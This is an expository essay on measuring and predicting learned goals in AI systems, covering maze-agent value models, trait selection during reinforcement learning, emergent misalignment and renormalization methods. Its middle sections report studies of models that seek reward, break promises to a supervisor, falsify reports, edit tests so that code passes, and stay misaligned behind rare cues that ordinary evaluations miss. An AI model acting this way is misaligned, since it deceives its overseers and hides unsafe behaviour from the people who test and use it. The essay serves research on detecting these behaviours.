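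Ignoring the order of the stages worsens the fit to all agents by surprisingly little, 0.0021. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. The gap between the versions with and without order was larger, 0.0167, when they fitted both to one-stage agents and tested them on two-stage ones. One-stage agents have no stage order, so the two versions should enter that test with nearly the same fitted parameters, and the gap should come mostly from order. In the fit to all agents, fitting the version without order may have adjusted S to compensate for the missing information.

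### What the experimenters supplied

Brown and Young fitted all 57 of the model's parameters to about 82,000 records of how often an agent chose each object, and used nothing from the network's weights or architecture. If a designer changed the network or drew the objects differently, someone would have to train and test new agents before the model could forecast anything. The model is still useful when many agents that take little compute to train can stand in for one that takes a lot, provided that they generalize alike.

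The formula itself might have a deeper basis. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models that learn one task after another without returning to earlier ones. Each new task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. For a task with a single example x and right answer y, the update is

$$\boldsymbol w\;\to\;\boldsymbol w+\frac{y-\boldsymbol w\cdot\boldsymbol x}{\lVert\boldsymbol x\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol x ,$$

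which becomes Brown and Young's formula if x is Sᵀφ and y is 1/τ. Evron and colleagues point out that results for linear models carry over to networks in the lazy regime, where the features barely change. In such a network, x would be the slope of the output with respect to the weights. Theorists might then be able to compute something like SSᵀ from the untrained network, by measuring how similar those slopes are for different objects. That would turn a fitted table into a derived one. But the maze agents learned from reward instead of right answers, and nobody has shown that they trained lazily.

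The connection also predicts that the order effect would disappear if training kept cycling through tasks that have a common solution, because repeating the cycle brings the weights ever closer to that solution, though perhaps slowly. In the worked example, alternating between the red cross and the black cross would bring the weights toward 1 for red, 1 for black and 2 for cross, whichever goal came first. Brown and Young's data can't test this prediction, since none of their agents had more than two training stages.

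The experimenters also supplied the list of features, and the right features aren't always the ones a person would name. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then offered each a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others the gem. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so the agents could have learned to detect the yellow line through either. Those that used the green channel probably preferred the green line for its colour, which a model with "yellow" and "line" as its features would have mistaken for a preference for shape.

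For the mouse in the running example, the designer would need to list "cheese" and "corner". If the cheese was always in the corner and both features were equally salient, each would get half the target value, and the model would predict an even split once the cheese moved. A difference in salience would make the split uneven. If the designer had not thought of the corner as a possible goal and left it off the list, the model would predict that the mouse seeks cheese.

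The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values may also be too simple. The best possible loss falls from 0.1247 to 0.0921 when every object can have its own value, so some agents seem to value particular combinations, such as a red cross, differently from that sum. Among the versions without influence between features, adding combinations reduced the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605. Brown and Young built their objects from a colour and a shape, which suits a sum, and they acknowledge that other goals may not split into parts so neatly.

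### One seed for each training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. The similar strengths of red and blue (4.52 and 4.84) support this argument. Pooling histories can reveal a feature's average effect, but not how much two agents with the same history would differ.

Small trained agents might differ a great deal in the goals they learn. The 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on the yellow line varied only in their seed, which also determined the training mazes. In another experiment with 512 seeds, just one agent trained on a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly competent. Brown and Young avoided the ambiguity of yellow by giving red, blue and green one channel each, so their agents may be more alike. They also note that their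 networks' preference for shape may be specific to the architecture.

Repeated seeds would also show how much of the remaining error comes from differences between seeds. The limits in the table come from fits to each agent's own choices, which include the effects of its seed. A better model could close the gap between 0.1513 and 0.1247 if seeds cause little of it, but no forecast from training history alone could do so if they cause much of it. Training ten agents on each of a few histories would be enough for a first estimate.

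### Values as macroscopic variables

These values do better on compression than on the other three tests for a macroscopic variable. The model describes each agent with ten numbers instead of millions of weights, and the loss stops improving beyond eight numbers per agent.

The model also assumes closure, meaning that only the current values and the next stage of training determine what comes next. The predictions for two-stage agents partly support this. Rescorla and Wagner made the same assumption about animals, but experiments contradicted it. Animals that have learned a signal and then unlearned it usually relearn it faster than they first learned it, even though their behaviour in between shows no trace of it. A maze agent might also keep traces of an old goal that its choices don't reveal. Researchers could test this by giving the same further training to two agents with the same preferences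 but different histories, then comparing the results.

Brown and Young did not repeat their runs with different seeds, so the robustness of their results is untested. They also did not test interventions inside the network. They changed an agent's values only by training it further, and did not look for those values in its activations. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), the research agenda that grew out of this work, describes such variables as lying between behaviour and the network's internals, and judges them by how well they predict behaviour. They need not correspond to any particular set of neurons. Still, a simple internal change can control which goal is pursued in at least one other maze agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that this agent collected a blue key first in 93% of trials, but went for the green key first in 94% when the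 same constant was added to every activation in a layer.

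## Do aggregate laws hold for the goals of large language models?

Nobody has yet found a law for the goals of large language models comparable to the gas law. A physical law relates measured quantities by a formula that also holds for systems that weren't used to find it. Brown and Young's account of maze agents is a fitted description rather than a law, because its 57 numbers came from agents much like the ones it predicts. Most findings about language models are at an earlier stage, where researchers have observed a regularity, sometimes repeatedly, but have no formula for it.

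Researchers usually count *traits* in language models, since these models don't move towards a visible target such as a piece of cheese. A trait is a recognizable pattern in a model's responses, such as flattering the user or looking for the tests that will score its code. Its frequency is the share of responses that show it. Aggregate theory deals with summary quantities like this, so researchers can ask what equation the frequency follows during training.

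### How a trait spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why bad traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the team, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, wants measurements that can test them. They checked the framework in experiments on several training pipelines and models. TSD predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

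Evolutionary biologists have long split up changes in traits. Their best-known tool is the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here z measures the trait in each individual, w is the individual's reproductive success, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, the change because individuals with the trait reproduce more or less than the rest. The second is transmission, the change because offspring differ from their parents.

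For a language model, attempts at a task can be treated as individuals and reward as reproductive success. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a programming task include reasoning about what the grader will check. These attempts get an average reward of 0.8, and the rest get 0.6. The covariance between the trait and reward is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average reward is 0.62. If a round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises by 0.018 / 0.62 ≈ 0.029, from 10% to 12.9%. The transmission term is zero here, but it would matter if rewarding the other attempts also made reasoning about the grader more common.

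The Price equation is true of any population, so no experiment could refute it. According to *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013), it also can't forecast many generations on its own, because each new step requires the whole distribution of traits and the equation gives only the average. Forecasting is even harder in reinforcement learning because rewards change as the model improves. If the ordinary attempts also came to earn 0.8, the covariance would drop to zero and the trait would stop spreading.

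Even if a decomposition is not a law, it can help a developer identify the pressure that makes a bad trait more common and try to remove that pressure. To make a forecast, the developer would have to predict the pressures late in training from what they can measure at the start.

### More varied training

The prediction about variety does go beyond accounting, and a simplified calculation shows why it might be right. Suppose K environments share a fixed number of training steps equally. In each one, the model can learn a trick that works only there, or it can reason about what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Both raise the reward by the same amount. In the plainest form of policy-gradient training, the probability p of a rare strategy grows roughly as

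$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx c\,p^2 ,$$

where c depends on the learning rate and the extra reward. One factor of p is there because the model gets feedback on a strategy only when it tries it. The other is there because a push of a given size changes a small probability only slightly. A strategy that starts at p₀ stays rare until about t = 1/(c p₀) and then takes off.

Each local trick gets only a share 1/K of the training, so it has to wait K times as long. Reasoning about the grader, with a starting probability q₀, benefits from every environment and waits 1/(c q₀). It takes off first if

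$$K>\frac{p_0}{q_0}.$$

If the model starts by trying each trick in 1% of attempts and grader reasoning in 0.01%, the threshold is 100 environments. With 10 environments, the tricks become common ten times sooner than grader reasoning, and with 1,000, grader reasoning becomes common ten times sooner than the tricks. Whichever becomes common first earns most of the reward and leaves little to reinforce the other, much as in gradient starvation.

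*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion with another toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to win. The boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, as K = p₀/q₀ would be.

But the position of the boundary depends heavily on the learning rule. Some policy-gradient methods follow the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a rare strategy grows in proportion to its probability p instead of p². The waiting time then depends only on the logarithm of the starting probability, and the threshold in the example falls from 100 environments to 2. Variety helps the general strategy under both rules, so I expect the predicted direction to be much more reliable than any predicted number.

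The starting probabilities, which come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning, matter just as much. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same pattern, in which strategies that are already common gain the most, so chance can have lasting effects. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own reward for each answer and ran the training with 60 random seeds. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One model came to claim human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, and another learned to praise its own answer as complete and well structured. This was a toy project with an unusually permissive reward, but it shows how much the results of identical setups can differ when the reward does not favour a particular outcome.

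Varied training environments also don't favour reward-seeking in particular. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic carries over well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. Selection can't determine which of these a model learns, just as it can't determine whether the mouse learns to seek the cheese or the corner when the cheese is always in the corner.

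### Siding with the grader

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing agent that spins its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A language model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly instead.

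*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act alike. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart, which is also the purpose of moving the cheese.

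The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops, and another learned the reverse. The researchers didn't use the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may recognize this as a test. They also had to describe two authorities with opposed preferences, because in early trials with only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

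They then compare two copies of the model. One has learned that the grader prefers a certain coding habit and the other authority dislikes it, and the other has learned the opposite. If the first copy uses the habit in a share p₁ of its answers and the second in a share p₂, the gap in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the authority each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

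They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, in a run that taught capabilities without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth was not just a stronger response to documents of every kind. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

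The differences were larger on tasks involving honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
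|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any documents. Both of the early checkpoint's figures were well below its starting rate, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The comparison between columns is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

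Training a model to hack its reward also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, this model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

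Højmark and colleagues stress that their trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This could mean that reward-seeking depends on the details of training. It could also mean that the documents didn't work on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

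The carefully measured rise in o3 fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the run had only one mix of environments. A direct test would train some copies of a model on 10 environments and others on 1,000, using the same amount of compute, and compare their gaps.

Someone could also try to extrapolate the trend. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main part of the weight change during reinforcement learning grows linearly, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating from early checkpoints sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This is closer to a physical law than anything known about traits, but it concerns performance, not whom a model sides with.

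### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code. Models trained on matched control data did not. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and number sequences with sinister associations, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Emergent Mirage*.

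An account of selection within the training tasks could not predict this by itself, because the trait changes in situations that training never included. A theory would have to explain how a change in one situation carries over to another.

Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed similar internal directions for misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for *personas*, the characters a model can play. A feature for a toxic persona was the best predictor of emergent misalignment, and changing its activity could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. These results suggest a partial explanation, in which training a model to give reckless financial advice makes it more like the kind of character who would give it, and the model then answers other questions as that character would.

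A persona of this kind does well on two of the tests for a macroscopic variable, because it compresses many behaviours into one quantity and intervening on it changes those behaviours. But researchers found the feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so it explains a change that had already happened.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to a forecast. A model's activations on the test questions before harmful fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer each question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts in overlapping directions, which could explain why the misalignment spreads. When the researchers varied the learning schedule, they didn't find a strong alternative solution that fitted the narrow data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. If that holds more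 widely, the broad misalignment is a stable result of the data and the model, but the evidence so far is correlational.

*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how training a model on one propensity changes others. A research group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 propensities and measured the effect on all 24. Outsiders submitted theories or predictions before the group released the data. The score was a rank correlation, where 0 means no information and noise in the data limited the best possible score to 0.85. The top outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 on the cases it covered, or 0.28 with its many blanks counted as predictions of no effect. A hypothesis based on human psychology scored 0.30. Current theories of how traits spread therefore predict some of the effects but miss most of the pattern.

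### Looking for a sharp transition

If emergent misalignment were a phase transition, researchers could look for an order parameter that changes abruptly during fine-tuning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) proposed the coherence of words as an order parameter for a model learning to write. This measure revealed a transition that wasn't visible in the loss curve. The model had 3.6 million weights and was trained on Shakespeare, so the result concerns vocabulary and not goals.

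For misalignment, Edward Turner and colleagues looked at the weights. They froze a language model and trained only a small *adapter*, an addition that could push its activations in a single direction. To detect a sudden turn, they compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values shortly before and after, using

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely. They reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states.

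Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 14 billion weights and 6,000 questions about money, each paired with a safe answer and a risky one. They trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The model became broadly misaligned. The adapter also turned suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't reappear in later phases. They conclude that such signals don't consistently track misaligned behaviour. The turn is therefore a poor order parameter, since it marked the transition only once.

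Answer length also partly explained their behavioural results. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then seemed to resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

The scoring method can also create an apparent jump. Rao and colleagues followed the usual practice of asking an AI judge to rate alignment from 0 to 100 and counting coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and an average that falls steadily from 60 to 40 to 20. The share below 30 then rises sharply, from about 0.1% to 16% to 84%, even though the ratings change smoothly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made the same objection to claims that abilities appear suddenly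 in large models. Researchers would need to show a jump in the ratings themselves, and preferably in several measures at once, before treating the change as a phase transition.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

A more serious problem for averages is that a model can remain misaligned in contexts the standard questions don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment. Developers can mix harmless examples into the harmful data, fine-tune the model afterwards on helpful and honest answers, or use *inoculation prompting*, which adds a training instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. All three could make a model look well behaved in ordinary tests. But when the conversation contained certain cues, the model was as broadly misaligned as one given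 no remedy.

The usual test consists of eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times. If none of them contains the cue, asking them more often won't help. Random sampling of real conversations isn't much better when the cue is rare. If the cue appears in one conversation in 1,000, and the model misbehaves in 40% of those, the overall rate is 0.04%. A sample of 400 conversations would contain no misbehaviour about 85% of the time. The average also doesn't reliably predict behaviour in deployment, because a model without the disposition and a model that shows it only in response to a cue can have nearly the same score and then behave very differently.

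Physicists have met a similar difficulty in *antiferromagnets*, materials in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions. The ordinary magnetization is zero, even though the moments are ordered. Physicists therefore flip the sign of every second moment before averaging, which gives an order parameter that detects the pattern. Researchers could likewise measure misalignment separately with and without the cue.

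Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the field may lack the right concepts for this kind of work. He suggests describing models by computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate, and choosing concepts that match how training changes a model. Such a description would include the cue from the start. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues are hard to predict or list in advance, whereas physicists know from the crystal which atoms to flip. Someone auditing a model for a hidden objective has the same problem and must find the right question before any average can help.

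## Can renormalization connect fine and coarse descriptions of a network?

Renormalization can connect fine and coarse descriptions of idealized networks, where it reproduces known laws for the loss, but researchers haven't yet used it to predict a learned goal. Physicists use the method to work out which details of a system still matter in a coarser description. The same question arises with a language model that misbehaves only after a rare cue, because an average over all conversations hides the cue's effect and a list of every weight is too long to be useful.

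### A chain of magnetic spins

The simplest example is a long row of atoms, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Each atom tends to line up with its two neighbours. The coupling K measures the strength of this tendency relative to the disturbance from heat, and the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+\cdots)}.$$

Suppose a physicist wants to keep only every second atom. Atom 2 interacts only with atoms 1 and 3, so the physicist adds up the terms for its two possible directions:

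$$e^{K(s_1+s_3)}+e^{-K(s_1+s_3)}.$$

The sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if atoms 1 and 3 agree, and 2 if they disagree. These two atoms never interacted directly, but they now behave as if a new coupling K′ joined them. Matching the ratio of the two cases gives

$$e^{2K'}=\tfrac12\left(e^{2K}+e^{-2K}\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tanh K'=\tanh^2 K .$$

The second form means that atoms two places apart keep the same correlation when they become neighbours. In this chain, the correlation between two neighbours, which is the average of s₁s₂, is tanh K, and the correlation between atoms r places apart is (tanh K)ʳ.

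If K = 1, the new coupling is 0.66. The physicist then renumbers the remaining atoms and repeats the process, which gives 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in turn. Removing atoms is *coarse-graining*, and renumbering them so that the new chain looks like the old one is *rescaling*. The *renormalization group* (RG) is the repeated use of both, and the path K follows is the RG *flow*.

### Where the flow leads

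A *fixed point* is a value that a step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where every atom points at random, and one at infinite K, where all the atoms point the same way. Near zero, K′ is about K², so a coupling of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 in one step. Physicists call a change *irrelevant* if it fades like this under coarse-graining.

Near the other fixed point, a small change grows. If one pair of neighbours in 1,000 disagrees, about one in 500 disagrees after one step, because each new pair spans two old links and either could contain the disagreement. After several more steps, disagreement is common. The tendency to disagree is therefore *relevant* at this fixed point, however rare disagreement was at first.

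Chains with different couplings can also end up the same. If the couplings alternate between 2 and 0.696, the formula becomes tanh K′ = tanh 2 × tanh 0.696, which again gives K′ = 0.66. After one step, this chain is identical to the one that started with K = 1 everywhere, so nobody could recover the alternating pattern from the coarse description. This is a small case of universality. The most striking cases occur in two or three dimensions, where another fixed point, at a finite coupling, governs the transition at which a magnet loses its magnetization. Very different materials follow the same power laws near that transition.

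Even for magnets, the choice of coarse-graining matters. On a two-dimensional grid, removing every second atom creates new couplings between distant atoms. Keeping all these couplings makes the coarse description unwieldy, but dropping some makes it inexact.

### What scale could mean in a network

On the chain, scale is distance. Nobody has an equally obvious measure of scale for a network, but there are several candidates. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) discusses most of them.

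| Candidate for scale | Fine end | Coarse end |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Raw input | Features close to the answer |
| Eigenvalues of a kernel | Patterns the network hardly learns | Patterns it learns easily |
| Noise level in a diffusion model | Textures and edges | Overall composition |
| Length of text | Grammar and single words | Topic, speaker and tone |
| Dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder | Many narrow features | A few broad features |

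Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are among the clearest examples. Adding noise to a photograph erases its fine details first. Greenspan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added noise to an image and then used the model to remove it. Beyond a critical amount of noise, the resulting image no longer belonged to the original class. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that text and image diffusion models also learn in stages, across levels of abstraction, and compares this process to renormalization.

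Roberts and Yaida studied a different kind of flow, in which signals change from layer to layer before training. With some settings of the random starting weights, different inputs become indistinguishable in the late layers, while with others, tiny differences grow until nearly identical inputs look unrelated. Engineers want settings at the boundary between the two, where signals are preserved through a deep network. *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (Erbin, Lahoche and Samary, 2021) describes a related flow through the space of possible networks, in which changing the spread of the starting weights takes the place of changing scale.

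Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity with a dictionary of features, also seem to have an adjustable resolution. A single feature for scientists in general in a small dictionary may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues doubt that dictionary size alone is the right scale and expect any natural scale to combine several of the candidates. A hierarchy based on text length, for instance, need not match one based on kernel eigenvalues.

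### Who does the coarse-graining?

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish *implicit renormalization*, in which a network discards detail during training or while processing an input, from *explicit renormalization*, in which a researcher simplifies a description of the trained network. For example, a researcher who sets the dictionary size of an autoencoder chooses how much detail to keep, but that choice may not match the detail the network itself uses.

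They propose a research agenda called *scale-aware interpretability*, which aims to make the two match. A method of this kind would start with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more behaviours to preserve, each with a tolerated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect the chosen behaviours, together with a bound on the effect of everything left out. If X is the behaviour, z the network's internal state and δ any allowed change confined to the discarded features, the strongest form of the bound is

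$$|X(z+\delta)-X(z)|\le\varepsilon .$$

This condition is demanding because it must hold for "any allowed change". Suppose a researcher discards 1,000 features, each of which can move X by 0.001 in either direction. Their combined effect is typically about 0.03 if the directions are random, but 1 if they are all the same. A test on ordinary inputs would probably find an effect near 0.03, but a hidden goal or an adversary might make the features all move X in the same direction.

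Current tools provide no such bound. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activity well, but this doesn't show how much the parts they miss could matter. The lack of a bound is one source of the false confidence that Barez and colleagues warn about, and finding one would be a real advance.

Greenspan and colleagues have not yet filled this gap. They plan to build a toy model in which renormalization can be shown to work, then a general tool for real networks. They model this plan on sparse autoencoders, where a toy model led to a widely used tool in under a year. They expect to establish strict bounds in toy models first, and acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken in realistic models or require too much computation.

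### From an analogy to a calculation

Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab started much of this work in 2014 with an exact mapping between a renormalization scheme and a network built from restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network that learns how probable different patterns are. In this mapping, depth in the network corresponded to scale. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggested that these networks don't always find the large-scale features physicists look for without further assumptions. Many later comparisons were looser. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure of MLP Residual Networks*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) complain that these comparisons remained metaphors, without measurements.

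Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, got a quantitative prediction out of the method. They studied very wide networks in the lazy regime, where internal features barely change. Before training, the outputs of such a network follow a *Gaussian process*, a bell curve extended to whole functions. A *kernel* records how closely the outputs for any two inputs tend to agree. Theorists split it into independent patterns called *modes*, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the untrained network leans towards that pattern. In the simplest approximation, after training on n examples whose answers contain noise of variance σ², the network has learned a fraction

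$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/n}$$

of each mode. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, it learns 91% of a mode with λ = 0.1 and only 9% of one with λ = 0.001.

Howard and the others removed the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, a few at a time, just as the physicist removes atoms. The removed modes act on the remaining ones like extra noise. If c is the sum of their eigenvalues, then

$$\sigma^2\;\to\;\sigma^2+c .$$

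The procedure stops at the first mode the network can learn, so the amount of data determines how coarse the final description is.

This small correction changes the predicted scaling law. Suppose the kth eigenvalue is 1/k², the target contains the modes in the same proportions, and the answers are noiseless. Removing every mode beyond the kth adds effective noise of about 1/k. The network has half-learned the kth mode when its eigenvalue equals this noise divided by the number of examples, n. Then 1/k² = 1/(kn), so k = n, and the network learns about as many modes as it has examples. The error from the remaining modes is roughly 1/n, so ten times the data cuts the error tenfold. With a fixed amount of noise, the error would fall only as 1/√n. The renormalization argument for the faster law is heuristic, but the result agrees with one that other theorists had derived differently.

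Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, added the rescaling step so they could ask which changes to a network are relevant. They introduced a weak nonlinear term that could represent the effects of finite width or a different loss function. As they removed hard-to-learn modes, the term grew at a varying rate. In one example, halving the range of modes increased its strength by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3.

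More data leaves fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the term can grow less. Two networks that differ noticeably after training on little data therefore become more alike as the data increase, and both approach the infinitely wide network. This form of universality may help predict a large network from theory, but it concerns only more data of the same kind. For example, training two mice on a million more mazes with the cheese in the corner would make them more alike in such mazes, but would not teach either to prefer cheese when it is elsewhere.

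### Tests on trained networks

In *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), Haggi-Mani and Rish then tested the idea by training six-layer networks to fill in missing symbols in sequences. They trained networks with and without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on other positions in a text. They generated the sequences from an alphabet of 16 symbols, with each symbol depending directly only on the one before, much as in the chain of spins. After ten places, the correlation between symbols falls to about 0.03% of its original strength in one dataset and about 22% in the other.

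The study treated attention as a disturbance to the simpler network and tested whether it would grow or fade from layer to layer. Attention was irrelevant on the short-memory data, where it made almost no difference to the loss (2.767 with attention and 2.766 without). On the long-memory data it was relevant, cutting the loss from 2.230 to 2.018, and the network used about 24 internal directions in its last layer instead of two.

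The difference in loss is expected, since a network without attention has no access to the other symbols. The theory's prediction of where attention would matter most is stronger evidence for it. Switching attention off in the first layer shifted the internal representation more than four times as much as switching it off in any later layer. However, the central formula assumes that attention causes only a small shift, which isn't true for the long-memory data, the case of most interest.

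The short-memory result is more relevant to goals. The two networks had almost the same loss, but their representations had a similarity of only 0.10, where 1 means identical geometry. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the difference has no functional significance. That is reasonable for the task they trained on, but networks with such different representations could still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

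Their earlier paper shows how easily the choice of summary can mislead. The researchers tested whether networks without attention compress their input from layer to layer. When they averaged each sequence before measuring, the long-memory data seemed to show a 6.5-fold compression. When they measured each position separately, the compression disappeared, and they concluded that networks compress only what is irrelevant. But the later paper reports a 7.1-fold compression for the same kind of network and data, with positions measured separately, which casts doubt on the claim of selective compression.

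*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to the procedure for spins. It studies *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. The method merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and summarizes the interactions with two numbers before merging and two after. It repeats this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, and a straight-line fit to the 65 before-and-after pairs gives an estimated flow. Unlike atoms on a chain, the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the result may depend on how researchers group them.

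For large pretrained language models, the evidence is more suggestive than exact. Haggi-Mani and Rish cite 2026 work by Fernando and Guitchounts in which training made the spectrum of the representations change steadily from layer to layer. Some disturbances grew with depth while others faded. This resembles a renormalization flow, but nobody had predicted its fixed points.

A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes another method, which coarse-grains the *tangent kernel*. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input would change the output for another. The method turns the kernel into a random walk that usually steps between strongly coupled inputs, or between strongly coupled weights. Groups that trap the walk for a long time become the coarse variables. An eigenvalue λ of the walk corresponds to a waiting time of −1/ln λ steps, so eigenvalues of 1, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30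 would mean a permanent state, two slow processes of about 50 and 20 steps, and a fast one lasting less than a step. The large gap after the third eigenvalue would suggest three groups. This method is attractive because the network's own structure sets the number of groups. If there is no gap, no clean coarse description exists at that scale.

### Objections to renormalizing networks

The most basic difficulty is the lack of a natural distance. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that the field has no precise notion of scale for data or models. Erbin and colleagues had already argued that a kernel can supply the missing structure, because its eigenvalues order the modes even when the inputs have no positions. This works mathematically, and the scaling law from the Gaussian process shows that it can be useful. But a kernel's modes also depend on which inputs are common, so this measure of scale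 changes with the data.

Another worry is that many coarse-graining schemes are possible. Physicists accept this because different schemes often lead to the same large-scale description. For networks, researchers would have to show such agreement case by case, and the conflicting measurements of compression suggest that they can't assume it. They should check that a coarse variable appears under different schemes before treating it as a fact about the network.

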